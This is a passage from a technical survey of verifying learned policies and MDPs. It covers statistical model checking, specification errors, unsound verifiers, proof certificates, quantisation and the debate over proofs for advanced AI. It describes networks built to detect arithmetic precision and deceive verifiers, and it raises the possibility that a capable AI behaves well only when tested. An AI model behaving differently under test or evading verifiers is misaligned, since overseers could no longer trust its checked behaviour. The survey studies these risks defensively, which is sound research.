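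Some of these losses may come from the extraction method. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. The trees of Kinská and colleagues are tiny and provably close to optimal on many finite models. Ordinary training can also miss good small policies. Zhu and colleagues failed to train a linear controller directly for a pendulum with limited force, but quickly found one by imitating a network.

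The evidence favours extraction for protocols, grid problems and simple control tasks, where small policies often lose little or no performance. For tasks like running, a shield is more promising, because the small policy then only has to be safe. Zhu and colleagues cite a robot for which a linear controller could keep it standing but could not make it walk efficiently.

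## What a positive verdict guarantees

Suppose a solver has proved that a robot reaches its goal with probability at least 0.7. To conclude that the real robot will do so, an engineer needs four premises:

1. The model matches the world.
2. The property expresses what the engineer wants.
3. The computation is right.
4. The deployed policy is the one the solver checked.

### Does the model match the world?

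SMPMC requires the exact transition probabilities, and most methods for checking networks over many steps require a model of how the environment responds to each action. Marzari and colleagues list model mismatch, disturbances and changing environments among the field's open problems.

A small error in the model can reverse a verdict. On the four-cell grid, the north-then-east policy has value 0.790 in the model, where a move works with probability 0.8. If the real floor is more slippery, so that a move works with probability 0.75 and skids into the pit with probability 0.15, the value is (0.75/0.9)², or about 0.694. The policy then fails the requirement of 0.7, even though the proof about the model is correct.

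A policy can also depend on a seemingly unimportant detail of the model. The five-node tree that Heck and colleagues found for Rocks-6-4 covers the grid only because the agent sometimes slips. Without slipping, the agent would never collect the rocks off its route. Requiring the policy to work in several environments helps only if at least one of them behaves like the real world.

### Estimating the probabilities from data

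When the probabilities are unknown, an engineer can estimate them by trying each action many times. Statistical model checking puts an interval around each observed frequency and solves the resulting interval MDP for the worst and best cases. The result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with a chosen confidence, the true value lies within a chosen distance of the reported one.

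The usual interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality. After n tries, the observed frequency differs from the true probability by c or more with probability at most δ, where

c = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

All the intervals have to be right at once. The standard solution is to divide the permitted error probability among all the transitions, as *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does.

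The north-then-east policy uses two moves with three possible outcomes each, so there are six probabilities to estimate. For 95% confidence, each gets δ = 0.05/6, and ln(2/δ) is about 5.48. Suppose the observed frequencies are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the worst case, each move works with probability 0.8 − c and the robot falls into the pit with probability 0.1 + c, so the value is at least

((0.8 − c) / 0.9)²

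This is at least 0.7 if c is at most 0.047, which takes about 1,250 tries of each move. Proving a value of at least 0.78 would take about 104,000 tries of each move, because c would have to be nine times smaller and the number of tries grows with 1/c².

With 1,250 tries, each probability is known to within 0.047, but the value is known only to within about 0.09 (between 0.700 and 0.885). Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, warn that the value can be less precise than the probability estimates used to compute it. The robot makes only two successful moves to reach the goal, and in longer tasks the errors can add up much further.

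Dividing the error probability among 60,000 transitions instead of six raises ln(2/δ) from 5.48 to 14.7, so each action needs less than three times as many tries for the same c. The total number of tries grows by more than that because there are more actions. Hoeffding's inequality is also very conservative in practice. Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100 by using tighter intervals and the known structure of the MDP.

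Many tools collect some data, compute the bounds, and collect more if the bounds are too wide. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most earlier work reused the full error probability in every round. This is like repeating an experiment until the result looks right, and it invalidates the published correctness proofs. With the usual kinds of interval and a small error probability, if the rounds go on forever, some interval is certain to miss the true value for at least some transition probabilities.

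Giving each round its own share of the error probability, for instance half in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on, repairs the guarantee, but the intervals never shrink to zero if every round adds the same number of samples. After i rounds of 100 samples, ln(2/δ) has grown by i · ln 2 while n is 100i, so c stays above √(ln 2 / 200), about 0.059. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, intervals constructed to be valid at every sample size simultaneously. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

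These guarantees assume that the probabilities stay the same. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's inequality does not apply if the environment changes during data collection. None of these intervals covers changes after deployment either, such as worn tyres.

### Goals that no fixed amount of data can settle

For some goals, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough to guarantee that a learned policy is probably near-optimal. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that an algorithm can give this PAC guarantee in every environment for a linear temporal logic (LTL) goal if and only if a fixed number of steps always suffices to tell whether a run meets the goal. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" satisfies this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the pit" do not.

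The argument uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action leads to the goal. Repeating that action eventually reaches the goal with certainty, while repeating the other never does. If p is one in a billion, an agent that makes a million tries has about a 0.1% chance of leaving the start state. If it never leaves, it can only guess which action is right. For any number of tries the algorithm settles on, there is a p small enough that the agent will probably have to guess.

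With a limit of 100 steps, the problem disappears. Even the right action then has at most a one in ten million chance of success, so a wrong guess can lower the chance of success by no more than that.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows nothing about the probabilities. It therefore doesn't apply to SMPMC, which is given them all, and a PAC guarantee becomes possible if the learner has a lower bound on every non-zero probability. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, present an algorithm that needs no such bound. In stage k, it assumes that every non-zero probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and sets the permitted error and failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. The assumption eventually becomes true. Since the failure probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many stages fail, and from some point on the algorithm produces only optimal policies.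 But that point depends on unknown properties of the MDP, so an observer can't tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

Another option is to change the goal to one stated in a logic with discounting, as Delgrange recommends. Some of these logics are learnable with PAC guarantees. Under discounting, however, a crash counts for less the later it happens, which may not be what the engineer wants from a safety requirement.

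### Does the property express what the engineer wants?

Aurora, the neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data, has been proven to satisfy a property and still misbehaves. Under excellent conditions it always raises its rate at least once in every two decisions, but it can also lower it, which it should never do. The property permits even a controller that alternately raises its rate by 1% and cuts it by 5%, whose rate would fall to about an eighth of its starting value after 100 decisions. Amir and colleagues discovered Aurora's fault only because they checked a second property.

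Formulas are also easy to get wrong. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. They write this as

□ C_busy ⇒ ¬C

where □ means "always" and C means that the robot is in the conference room. By the usual convention, □ applies only to what directly follows it. The formula then means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it at the start. A robot that starts in the storage room, as theirs does, could walk into every meeting without violating it. The intended formula is □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C).

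Such gaps are especially dangerous in synthesis, because a synthesis tool may return any policy that fits the formula, including one that no engineer would have considered. Engineers can also use the solver to expose a gap, by searching for a policy that satisfies the formula but has an obvious fault, such as entering an occupied room. If such a policy exists, the formula is too weak. This check only catches faults that somebody thinks to look for.

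### Is the computation right?

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in model checkers: ordinary bugs, unnoticed unsoundness in the algorithms, rounding, and faults in third-party software the tools use.

Heck and colleagues' experiments used a precision of 10⁻⁴. At that precision, a tool might wrongly accept the best policy on the four-cell grid, whose value is 0.79012, for a threshold of 0.7902. Recomputing the value with exact fractions would reveal the mistake. Wrongly rejecting a partial assignment is worse, because the learned conflict excludes every policy that completes it, and an answer of "unsatisfiable" leaves no policy to check. An error of 10⁻⁴ matters little if the probabilities are estimated from data, since 1,250 tries left an uncertainty of 0.047 in each.

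Rounding has also undermined proofs about neural networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to construct cases showing that two verifiers are unsound.

Ordinary bugs in a verifier are hard to find because, when no tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether "safe" is the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) solves this with networks trained to have counterexamples that the usual search methods miss. It revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. The developers of α,β-CROWN then proposed a version of the benchmark for the yearly competition. Every problem in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues treat any claim of safety there as a probable bug. The 2026 edition, described by Ladner and colleagues, added a residual network, in which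 some connections skip layers. The test networks are small, and better search methods may find their counterexamples, so the benchmark needs regular updates. A verifier can pass it and still have bugs.

### Proofs that a simpler program can check

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but not bugs in the solver. A checkable proof, which some SMT solvers already produce, is a more thorough remedy. For a ReLU network, the proof can be a tree of case splits in which each branch ends with multipliers like those for a conflict in linear arithmetic. Marabou can produce such proofs.

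Chatterjee and colleagues do the same for MDPs. Their certificate for an upper bound assigns a number to each state. As with the guess in optimistic value iteration, the numbers are true upper bounds if one sweep raises none of them. On the four-cell grid, 0.80 for the start and 0.89 for the north-west cell form a certificate, with 1 for the goal and 0 for the pit:

| Cell | Drive north | Drive east | Claimed bound |
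|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 · 0.89 + 0.1 · 0.80 = 0.792 | 0.1 · 0.80 = 0.08 | 0.80 |
| North-west | 0.9 · 0.89 = 0.801 | 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.89 = 0.889 | 0.89 |

No result exceeds the bound in its row, so no policy reaches the goal with probability above 0.80. A reader can check this without knowing how the numbers were found.

For some lower bounds, the certificate also gives each state a whole number that acts as a distance to the goal. Like the numbers in the single-formula encoding, these rule out circular reasoning, where the bounds for states on a loop depend only on each other.

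Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates imply the claimed bounds, and generated a checker from this proof. They also extended Storm to produce certificates, which helped them find bugs in their own code. Ordinary floating-point runs produced many invalid certificates. They reduced the number by always rounding in the safe direction and by moving only part of the way towards the new value in each sweep.

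| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Certificates from exact policy iteration | usually at most twice the running time |
| Certificates from floating-point iteration | usually 1.5 to 4 times the running time |
| Exact policy iteration, certificate and verified checker | roughly twice the running time, plus some runs that hit the time or memory limit |
| Verified checker alone, up to about a million states | usually under 30 seconds |

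The two best methods together certified nearly nine in ten benchmarks, but generating certificates usually timed out for models with more than ten million states. The checker also doesn't verify the program that builds the MDP from the engineer's description, so a bug there could still lead to a correct proof about the wrong model.

The certificates could in principle make SMPMC's "unsatisfiable" verdict checkable. Each conflict would need a certificate for its upper bound, and Z3 would have to prove that the conflicts together exclude every assignment. The benchmark 4x3-95 with three memory states could require hundreds of thousands of certificates, each covering at most 54 states.

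### Is the deployed policy the one the solver checked?

A proof about a network holds for particular weights. Further training changes them, so the engineer has to repeat the verification. This can take less work than the first proof. If the old policy came with a barrier function, the solver only has to check whether that function also works for the new policy. Delgrange considers training first and verifying afterwards basically weak in this respect, because agents in changing environments must keep adapting.

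Engineers often quantise a network before deployment, which means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. This can change its decisions. Suppose a robot's scores for turning left and driving forward are

left = 0.37x₁ + 0.37x₂ and forward = 0.38x₁ + 0.13x₂

With both inputs equal to 1, left scores higher, 0.74 to 0.51. After rounding each weight to the nearest quarter, forward scores higher, 0.75 to 0.50. Real quantisation is usually finer, but a real network has many more weights to round.

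Even identical weights can give different results on different hardware, because processors add numbers in different orders. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A network can use such a sum as a hidden switch between behaviours. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and exploit the difference, and these networks misled every verifier tested.

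These networks were designed to deceive, and an ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a switch by accident. The attack matters most when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. Otherwise, a safety margin can help. If a proof shows that left scores at least 0.1 higher than forward throughout a region, and rounding shifts each score by less than 0.05, the decision stays the same. This argument still needs a proof of the rounding limit for the actual hardware. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about the deployed computation are significantly harder to compute than guarantees about ideal arithmetic. Small decision trees that compare whole numbers avoid the problem because these comparisons involve no rounding.

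### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of guarantee to the most capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose pairing such a system with a world model that describes how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability. The British research agency ARIA has funded work towards this through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

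The case for the proposal is that tests can miss rare failures, and a capable system might behave well only during tests. A proof covers every case in the model, and a small program can check it, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it, even if that was another AI system. The world model need not be exact, because it can give ranges of probabilities and the proof can use the worst case within them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler, verified system when the two differ. Other safety arguments also depend on assumptions about the world, but these often go unstated.

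Critics reply that the difficulty lies mainly in the world model and the specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, and that the most feared harms involve processes too complex to model with the necessary precision. No one has a model of biology and human behaviour that would let a solver prove that a piece of advice will not help someone cause a pandemic. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Assuming the worst wherever the model is uncertain does not solve this, because a model that cautious may rule out almost everything useful. The same problem appears on a small scale in Bacci and Parker's bouncing-ball example, where one abstraction gave a failure bound of 0.63 for a policy that a finer abstraction proved safe.

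Work from 2025 and 2026 mainly strengthens the computational side of the proposal. Certificates for MDPs now have verified checkers, and AI tools can help write verifiers, as Vibecheck's second place in the 2026 competition shows. Making proofs easier to produce does little to answer Dickson, because a proof can't show that its own model or specification is right. Proofs about the networks themselves are also far from the scale the proposal needs. Marzari and colleagues still list transformers, the architecture behind language models, as an open problem.

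The critics are therefore right about general-purpose systems for now, but the proposal is already realistic for narrow tasks in a well-understood environment, such as keeping a vehicle within a verified safe region. Delgrange (2026) proposes widening that range by having agents learn a world model and track where it is reliable. In his example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. The model's training data did not include the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected enough data there. Current estimates of a learned model's error often assume that the data stay the same or that the agent has already explored everything, and neither assumption holds for a robot that has just found a new route.
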